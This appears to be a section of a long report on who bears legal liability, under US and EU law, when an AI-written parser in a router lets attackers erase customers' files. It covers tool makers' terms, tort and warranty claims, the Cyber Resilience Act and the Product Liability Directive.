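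### The AI tool maker's terms

The contributor has a contract with the company whose tool wrote the parser, and such contracts put the risk on the user. GitHub tells users they are responsible for their content "and any harm resulting from it", provides its service as is and limits its own liability. The older Copilot terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Customer Responsibility for All Code*, stated more specifically that customers "retain all responsibility" for their code, including Copilot's suggestions. Those terms don't govern subscriptions that began or renewed after 5 March 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *GitHub Copilot Product Terms*. GitHub's *Customer Terms* now refers businesses that buy directly to separate Generative AI Services Terms.

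Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both leave ownership of the output with the user, tell users to check whether it suits their purpose and supply the service as is. On consumer plans, OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic uses the same formula but counts only six months of fees. A contributor who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, even if a court held him liable for every erased drive.

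Business customers often get an indemnity, a promise to defend them against certain claims and pay what a court awards. The well-known ones cover intellectual property:

| Provider | Who gets the indemnity | Which claims it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2024 terms for Copilot) | Business customers who use the filter for copied code | Copyright |
| OpenAI (2025) | Business and developer customers | Infringement of intellectual property |
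| Anthropic (2025) | Commercial customers | Infringement of intellectual property |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*. Under all three, the provider might defend the customer against a programmer's claim that the parser copied her code, but not against router owners' claims that it destroyed their files. The older Copilot terms had no separate promise. According to ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot*, they applied whatever defence the customer's main agreement already offered.

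Unpaid contributors with personal subscriptions get less indemnity protection than business customers. In July 2025, GitHub extended indemnity to preview features and lifted the usual cap on its liability for that indemnity, but only for customers with business agreements, according to its *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025).

None of these contracts binds the router's customers, who could sue the tool maker directly. They would first have to prove which tool wrote the parser, and they might not be able to without a mark on the commit. They would then have to persuade a court that a coding model is a product and that its design was defective.

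In many states, the second part depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The customers could point to the experiments by Sun and colleagues, in which adding one sentence about security made agents' code safer. The tool maker could answer that such reminders sometimes reduce the number of working programs, as in the BaxBench runs. It could also argue that a contributor, a maintainer and a company all accepted the parser afterwards, and each of those decisions gives a court a reason to hold someone else responsible.

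### The router company and its customers

The customers bought a physical product from the company, so they have claims against it that they have against nobody else. State commercial law implies a promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. Under the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a company that gives consumers a written warranty cannot exclude that promise entirely, but it can limit how long the promise lasts. A one-year limit would have expired before the attack. Companies can also exclude liability for further losses, such as lost files, unless a court finds the exclusion unconscionable.

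In a negligence claim, much depends on what the company knew. While the flaw was latent, the company could argue that it had tested the router properly and that nobody could be expected to find the mistake. Its position would be far worse if the flaw had received a CVE six months before the attack and the company had released no update. The attacker's crime is not a complete defence, because attacks on routers are foreseeable.

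Strict liability avoids some of the dispute about negligence. US courts disagree on whether software alone is a product, but a router plainly is one, and its software is part of it. The company can't escape liability by showing that a stranger wrote the parser, because a manufacturer is responsible for the parts it builds in. A missing length check is easy to explain to a jury as a defect, because the safer design needs only one more line of code. Courts in some states still consider whether the danger was foreseeable, which brings back part of the negligence dispute.

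The largest obstacle to negligence and product liability claims is the economic loss rule, which leaves purely financial losses to contract law. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held under maritime law that a manufacturer is not liable in tort when a product damages only itself. Most states have a similar rule. Damage to other property is an exception, so a case may depend on whether files count as property.

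| One customer's loss | Likely result in a tort claim |
|---|---|
| $120 for a new router | No recovery, because the product damaged itself |
| $90 for a ruined hard drive | Recovery, because the drive is other property |
| $800 to restore files erased from a working drive | Uncertain, because courts disagree on whether data is property |
| $1,500 of lost income | Probably none, unless it follows from damage to other property |

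An attack that wrecks the drive could therefore cost the company more than one that erases every family photo and leaves the drive working.

Even a good claim may not be worth bringing alone. A customer who lost $800 can't justify paying for experts to analyse a parser, and the sales terms may require arbitration and forbid customers to sue as a group. The Supreme Court upheld such a ban in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011).

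If the company does have to pay, it will find it hard to pass the cost on, because it accepted the library as is and has no contract with the maker of the contributor's AI tool. If it had bought a supported version of the library from a commercial supplier, it could have negotiated a warranty.

### Regulators and government buyers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can act even if no customer sues. It may pursue a company for deceptive claims about security, or for unfair practices that cause substantial harm consumers can't reasonably avoid. Its 2016 case against the router maker ASUS resembles the invented case. The FTC said attackers had used security flaws to reach more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. ASUS settled and agreed to independent security audits for 20 years.

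The FTC has also sued over risk alone, with less success. In its 2017 case against D-Link, another router maker, a judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified actual harm to consumers. Much of the deception claim survived, and D-Link settled in 2019. The customers' erased drives would be the kind of actual harm missing from that case. After Log4Shell, the FTC warned that it could act against companies that failed to repair the flaw, so a company that uses a free component is still responsible for patching it.

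Such cases rarely compensate anyone. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way to get refunds through the courts. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020, but only government lawyers can enforce that law.

The federal government has more direct power over its own suppliers. Following a 2021 executive order, it required companies to attest that they had developed their software securely. The attestations covered the supplier's whole product, including its open-source components, but not free software that an agency downloaded directly. The duty therefore fell on the company that sold the software, not on unpaid maintainers. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for.

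A supplier that misleads the government about security can still be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. The gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million in 2025 to settle allegations that it had sold agencies systems with known software weaknesses. The government did not have to show that anyone had broken into the systems. The law would not help the router's customers, who bought it for their homes.

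### Lawsuits so far

No US court is known to have decided who pays for an accidental security flaw in AI-written code. In the best-known case about a coding assistant, *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued in 2022 over copyright and open-source licences. Users sued the dating-safety app Tea after its 2025 leak, but there is no good evidence that an AI wrote the code responsible.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how courts might reason. A mother blamed a chatbot for her son's death, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that her product liability claims could proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app's design. The ruling came early in the case and involved a death, so a court could accept it and still reject a claim for lost files.

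The other case arose from a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike, which disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Delta Air Lines, which estimated its losses at about $500 million, sued CrowdStrike over the lack of testing. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which could avoid the liability limits in its contract. By the same reasoning, a router company that shipped AI-written code without testing it would face a greater legal risk than one that tested it and missed the flaw.

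### Who should bear the loss

In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), the Biden administration argued that the company that sells the final product should be liable, not the developers of its open-source components. It asked Congress to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. The router company chose the parser, earned money from it and was the only party able to test it inside the router and send customers an update. It could also have paid the maintainer for a security review.

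A company can't find every latent flaw in hundreds of components, many of which it never chose. One flaw in a shared component could also lead to claims against a thousand vendors in the same week, which makes the risk hard to insure. The strategy proposed a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability if they follow secure development practices. This would reward careful companies but leave their customers to bear their own losses.

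The AI LEAD Act, a September 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would also treat AI systems as products and let people sue their makers for defective design. The best argument for applying this to code is that one change to a model can prevent the same mistake in thousands of projects, while each vendor can repair only its own copy. Deng and colleagues found that newer models still repeated some earlier models' flaws, which suggests that easy improvements remain.

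But a tool maker doesn't know where its output will end up, and the same parser is harmless in a private script. Liability could also backfire if models write safer code than people. If a company's model cut the flaw rate from 2% to 1%, the company would face lawsuits over the remaining 1%, while the unpaid programmers whose work it replaced had faced none. Higher prices or more refusals might then push people back to writing the riskier code themselves. This objection is weaker where nobody reviews the model's work, since agents seem to do worse than people in that case.

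The case against holding anyone upstream liable is strongest for maintainers. Thomas Depierre, an open-source developer, argued in *I am not a supplier* (2022) that maintainers who give software away without promises have no business relationship with the companies that take it, and so don't owe them a supplier's duties. The threat of lawsuits would probably make many maintainers stop publishing, leaving nobody to repair their packages. Few volunteers could pay for thousands of erased drives, so making them liable would seldom compensate customers in the cases critics usually raise, where the vendor has gone bankrupt or sells from a country where customers can't sue.

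Depierre's argument doesn't carry over to companies that sell coding tools, because they have customers, revenue and control over the model. Senator Cynthia Lummis offered a different reason to protect them in her RISE Act, a bill from June 2025. It would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system, if the developers publish how it works and where it fails. The professional would remain responsible, because they know the client and can judge the output. That reasoning applies better to a security engineer who reviews every line than to a hobbyist who can't read the parser he submits. Programmers also don't usually hold the kind of licence the bill refers to.

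## Duties and liability under EU law

In the invented router case, an attacker used a flaw in an AI-written parser to erase files on customers' drives. If the company had sold the routers in the EU after the new rules took full effect, it would probably have to compensate customers for lost personal files, even if it had been careful. It could also be fined if it had neglected security. The contributor and the unpaid maintainer would normally owe nothing under either of the two main laws. The outcome under both laws depends on the finished product, so it would be much the same if a person had written the parser.

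The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties, which national authorities enforce. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products. The Act applies directly in every member state, but each state must write the directive into its own law.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and that someone supplies in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A free app can be covered if its maker earns money from it in other ways. The manufacturer is the person or company that develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A company that does this with a router is the manufacturer even if people outside the company wrote most of the router's software. An importer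 that sells the router under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's duties.

A manufacturer must give the router a level of security that suits the risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must then repair vulnerabilities and supply free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The attack came two years after the parser was merged, so most of the routers would still have been within that period.

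A company that sells a product with an undiscovered flaw doesn't break the rule on known vulnerabilities, but it may have broken others, such as the duty to test the product's security regularly. The highest fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

Routers are on the Act's list of important products, which need stricter checks. A router company may assess its own product only if it follows approved European standards or an accepted equivalent. As of September, the EU had not published the references of any such standards, according to Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an article for the French site LinuxFr.org. If they aren't published in time, router companies will need an outside body to assess their products.

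### Checking components from strangers

Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they build other people's components into their products, including free components whose authors have no duties under the Act. The Act's preamble lists four possible checks, of which manufacturers should use one or more, depending on the component's risk. The table applies these checks to the photo library that contained the parser.

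| Check | Could it have revealed the flaw? |
|---|---|
| Does the component have a CE mark, by which its maker declares that it meets EU rules? | No, because an unpaid project's library wouldn't have one |
| Does it get regular security updates? | No, because a well-run project can still contain a latent flaw |
| Do public databases list vulnerabilities in it? | No, because nobody had reported this one |
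| Does it pass additional security tests? | Yes, if a test used a file that stated a false length |

A company could therefore do three of the four checks properly and still miss the flaw. The Act doesn't require extra tests for every component, but a router's parser that reads files from any plugged-in drive is an obvious candidate for them. It isn't yet clear how much testing the authorities will expect, because this duty doesn't start until December 2027.

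The company must also keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in its product. The list must include at least the top-level dependencies, so it could leave out the photo library if another package had brought it in. Log4Shell, which strengthened the case for laws like this one, was usually deeper in the dependency chain.

A company that finds a flaw in a component must tell the maintainer, repair its own product and share any fix it has written. A shared fix could save the maintainer of the photo library some work, but somebody would still have to review it, and the company doesn't have to pay for the review.

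### Unpaid developers and open-source stewards

The Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects they aren't responsible for. These contributors therefore have no duties under it, whether they wrote the code themselves or had an AI agent write it.

The maintainer is responsible for the library but stays outside the Act as long as they don't monetise it. Individuals who earn money from a project without seeking a profit are also outside the Act, according to a draft answer in *Open source projects* (2025) from ORC WG, a working group that helps open-source projects follow the law.

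In July 2026 the Commission published guidance on such borderline cases, with 67 examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). According to the magazine Open Source For You, a project becomes commercial if it sells a paid edition or effectively requires donations for essential updates, but not if it accepts voluntary donations or sponsorship. A maintainer who receives €200 a month from sponsors would therefore have no duties, while one who gave security fixes only to donors could have all the duties of a manufacturer.

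If a foundation supports the photo library, it may be an open-source steward. Stewards are organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use and keep it viable. They must have a written security policy and cooperate with authorities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules.

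The definition of a steward differs between languages. In English, a steward is a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that manufactures anything. Fermigier notes that the French version uses "other than the manufacturer", which would exclude only the maker of the product in question. The guidance goes further than either version by allowing one company to be both the manufacturer of a program's paid edition and the steward of its free edition.

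That is a sensible result for companies that publish both, but it depends on guidance the Commission can revise. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding, so a court could read the law differently, although authorities are expected to consult it.

### Reporting since September 2026

Manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the deadlines. If the router company learns of the attacks at 9:00 on a Monday, it must send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available or, for a severe incident, a month after the fuller notification.

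Companies send the reports through one online platform to ENISA and a national response team, and must also inform affected customers. Authorities can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. Reporting doesn't in itself increase a company's liability.

The reporting duty covers only vulnerabilities that attackers have used, so the reports can't show how many latent flaws exist. According to Fermigier, a flaw in a component must also be reachable in the product for the duty to apply. Companies may have only hours to determine whether it is, and earlier studies showed how unreliable reachability analysis can be.

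In *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, Markovic (2026) confirmed on 14 September that the platform was running. Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published a count of reports so far, and their first required reviews are not due until September 2028.

The early evidence is therefore about the reporting platform itself. Fermigier found that companies had to type each report by hand into about twenty fields and could not attach files or connect their own software to the platform. This is a small burden for one company with one flaw, but a flaw in a shared component could force hundreds of companies to file similar reports on the same day.

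### When a vulnerability makes a product defective

Lawyers disagreed about whether software alone was a product under the EU's 1985 product liability law. The new directive settles that it is, whether it runs on a device or reaches users as an online service, according to the preamble as reproduced by Lexaris. But the preamble treats "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product, which could help the makers of AI coding tools.

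A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it and which cybersecurity requirements affect its safety. A vulnerability therefore doesn't automatically make a product defective. The router might be safe enough if no attacker could trigger the parser's flaw, but it would be very hard to argue that it was safe enough if the flaw let outsiders erase attached drives.

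Customers don't have to prove that the company was careless. The company is also liable if it fails to supply updates needed to keep the router safe while the software is under its control. A disclaimer in the sales terms can't exclude this liability. The attacker's crime doesn't reduce it either, though a customer who ignored an available update might receive less.

The company's best general defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that the company itself didn't know about it is not enough. States may restrict this defence. It looks weak for the parser, because missing length checks are among the best-known programming mistakes. AI tools will probably weaken it for other flaws too. Calif used them to find the OpenJDK flaw in about an hour, and a court may ask why a manufacturer couldn't have done the same.

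### What damage counts

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The next table shows how the directive would treat the kinds of loss considered earlier under US law.

| One customer's loss | Can the customer claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| €120 for a new router | No, because the defective product itself is excluded |
| €90 for a ruined hard drive | Yes, unless the customer used it only for work |
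| €800 to restore erased family photos | Yes |
| €800 to restore erased business records | No, because the data were for professional use |
| €1,500 of lost income | Only if it results from damage that the directive covers |

The third row shows the main difference from US law, where courts disagree on whether data is property. Under the directive, destroying or corrupting private data is a separate kind of damage, so customers don't have to show that data is property. A customer who can restore the photos from a backup at no cost has normally suffered no financial loss. If the attacker only copied the photos, the customer would have to rely on data protection law instead.

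Someone who keeps family and business files on the same drive could claim for the drive, since the property exclusion covers only things used exclusively for work. But they could claim only for the lost files that were private.

The directive also abolishes the €500 threshold for property damage. Small claims are still costly to bring individually, but EU law allows approved consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many customers at once.

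### Proving the claim

Customers still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive helps them in two ways. First, once customers have made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. The Cyber Resilience Act will make such orders more useful, because it requires manufacturers to keep a risk assessment and test reports for at least ten years.

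The directive also requires courts to presume some facts unless the company disproves them. A court must presume that the router was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the router did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. When the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, customers may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

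If the flaw had received a CVE six months before the attack and the company had released no update, the company would probably have breached its duty to repair vulnerabilities without delay. The customers could use the breach to have the router presumed defective, and the company would have to prove otherwise. If the flaw was still latent when the attack happened, there might be no such breach, and the customers would probably need an expert to explain the missing length check.

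### Which routers the new rules cover

The rules that apply to each router depend on when the company first supplied it for the EU market, which may be before a customer bought it. The main dates are 9 December 2026 for the directive and 11 December 2027 for most of the Act.

| Router first supplied | Duty to report attacks | Main security duties | Liability rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Yes, since 11 September 2026 | No | 1985 directive |
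| June 2027 | Yes | No | New directive |
| June 2028 | Yes | Yes | New directive |

A substantial modification can bring an older router under the new rules, but an ordinary security update doesn't count as one. Two routers of the same model can therefore come under different rules. The routers supplied in 2027 will still have to meet some security requirements, because separate EU rules for wireless equipment have applied since August 2025.

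EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for states to put the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025, but it isn't clear how many states will have their laws in force on time. If a state is late, customers there can't rely directly on the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough to create a claim for erased data. Customers might then have a claim against the state for failing to act.

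### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, required them to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. It could also have helped claimants whom the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as businesses and people harmed by discrimination.

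The proposal would probably have added little in the router case. An ordinary coding tool is not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. Customers would still have had to prove that the tool maker was at fault. The preamble also excluded damage that followed from a human decision when the AI system had only supplied information or advice. The tool maker could have argued that the contributor and the maintainer each made such a decision. The proposal was better suited to cases in which an agent published code without human approval.

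### The router case, party by party

The table applies if the company supplied the router after 11 December 2027 and the member state has put the directive into national law.

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Router company | All the duties of a manufacturer, with fines | Liable for covered damage without proof of fault |
| EU importer, if the company is outside the EU | Must check that the company has assessed the router | Liable alongside the company |
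| Contributor | No duties | Not liable if he worked outside any commercial activity |
| Unpaid maintainer | No duties unless the library is monetised | Not liable unless the library is supplied commercially |
| Foundation supporting the library | Light duties as a steward, without fines | Normally not liable |
| AI tool maker | Must secure its own tool if it is a covered product | Possibly liable, but untested |

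The directive excludes free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product and sells it, the company is liable for the defect, not the original developers. An "as is" clause in the library's licence therefore doesn't affect the customers' claim against the router company. The directive leaves national negligence law in place, so customers could still try to sue the contributor or maintainer, but they would have to prove fault.

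Who or what wrote the code could matter indirectly under both laws, though it is not the main test in either. If the company knew that the library's maintainers merged AI agents' code without reading it, it would have reason to test the library more thoroughly, and would find it harder to show due diligence if it didn't.

Applying the same rules to AI-written and human-written code is reasonable, because audits have not settled whether AI-written code is generally less secure. A rule that applied only to AI-written code would also be hard to enforce, since much of that code isn't marked as AI-written. Such a rule might also encourage programmers to remove the marks that exist.

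### When an AI tool maker could be liable

The maker of an AI tool would be most clearly exposed to liability if the tool caused the damage directly, for example if a coding agent running on someone's home computer deleted the family photos by mistake. The agent is software, the photos are private data and no other programmer was involved. The owner would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the maker could point to any warnings it had given.

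The router customers have a much harder case. They could argue that the coding tool was defective because it wrote unsafe code without a warning. The directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) confirms that it covers online services. If a court accepted the argument, the tool maker couldn't defend itself by blaming the contributor, the maintainer or the router company, because other people's mistakes don't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

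The tool maker could reply that it supplied only source code, which the directive treats as information. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021, when it ruled that wrong health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper only prints advice, while a coding tool is itself a product made to write code. The customers would also have to prove that a particular tool wrote the parser and that the tool's defect caused the loss.

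The tool maker's position would be weaker if it sold finished software. Some services now build and host whole applications for people who can't program. A service that supplies such an application under its own name looks more like a manufacturer than a supplier of code suggestions. But if customers publish the applications under their own names, they may be the manufacturers instead, even if they have never read the code.

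Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of a coding tool that runs on users' computers would have to secure that tool. Nothing in the Act suggests that the toolmaker would also count as the manufacturer of every program people write with it. The Act therefore puts pressure on AI companies mainly through their customers, who may demand safer output because they are responsible for the final product.

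### Objections from open-source groups

Open-source groups feared in 2022 that the proposed Act would make volunteers responsible for companies' products. The final text largely addresses that concern and comes close to Depierre's view that a maintainer who gives code away is not a supplier. Fermigier accepts that the text and the guidance spare individual contributors and projects that don't earn money.

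His remaining criticism is that the supporting system isn't ready. The Act allows for voluntary security attestations, which would let a project or its users show that a component had passed certain checks, but no attestation scheme existed in September. Without one, a hundred companies that use the photo library may each send the maintainer the same questionnaire. The maintainer has no duty to answer, but even ignoring that many requests is a burden.

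Many developers also don't know the rules. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the compliance deadline and unready for it. This matters less for volunteers exempt from the law than for small companies that sell a paid edition without realising that the law treats them as manufacturers.

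Fermigier also asks who will pay the maintainers. The Act requires companies to share their fixes but does not require them to share revenue. The Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* partly answers this with an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to support critical dependencies. The instrument could support components that no single company has a reason to fund. Its value will depend on how much money it receives and whether the dependencies it covers include small packages deep in the dependency chain.

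### Objections from consumer advocates

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, wanted companies to bear the burden of proving that their products were safe. It also wanted to abolish the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Businesses argued that fully reversing the burden of proof would encourage weak claims and make insurance more expensive. As a compromise, lawmakers kept the burden on consumers but added the disclosure rules and presumptions.

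The compromise would probably be enough for the router customers, because investigators can identify the missing length check. It would help a customer less if their files disappeared and nobody knew why, because they would first need enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the company might hold all the relevant records.

BEUC had also criticised the proposed AI Liability Directive because it would have left consumers to prove a company's fault. Now that the proposal has been withdrawn, people whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive have to rely on national negligence law, without the help with evidence that the proposal offered.

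The exemption for free software also leaves a gap in liability, because a customer who downloads the photo library directly and loses the same family photos may have no manufacturer to claim against. Depierre's argument and the risk of driving volunteers away are good reasons to exempt the maintainer, but the customer still bears the loss.
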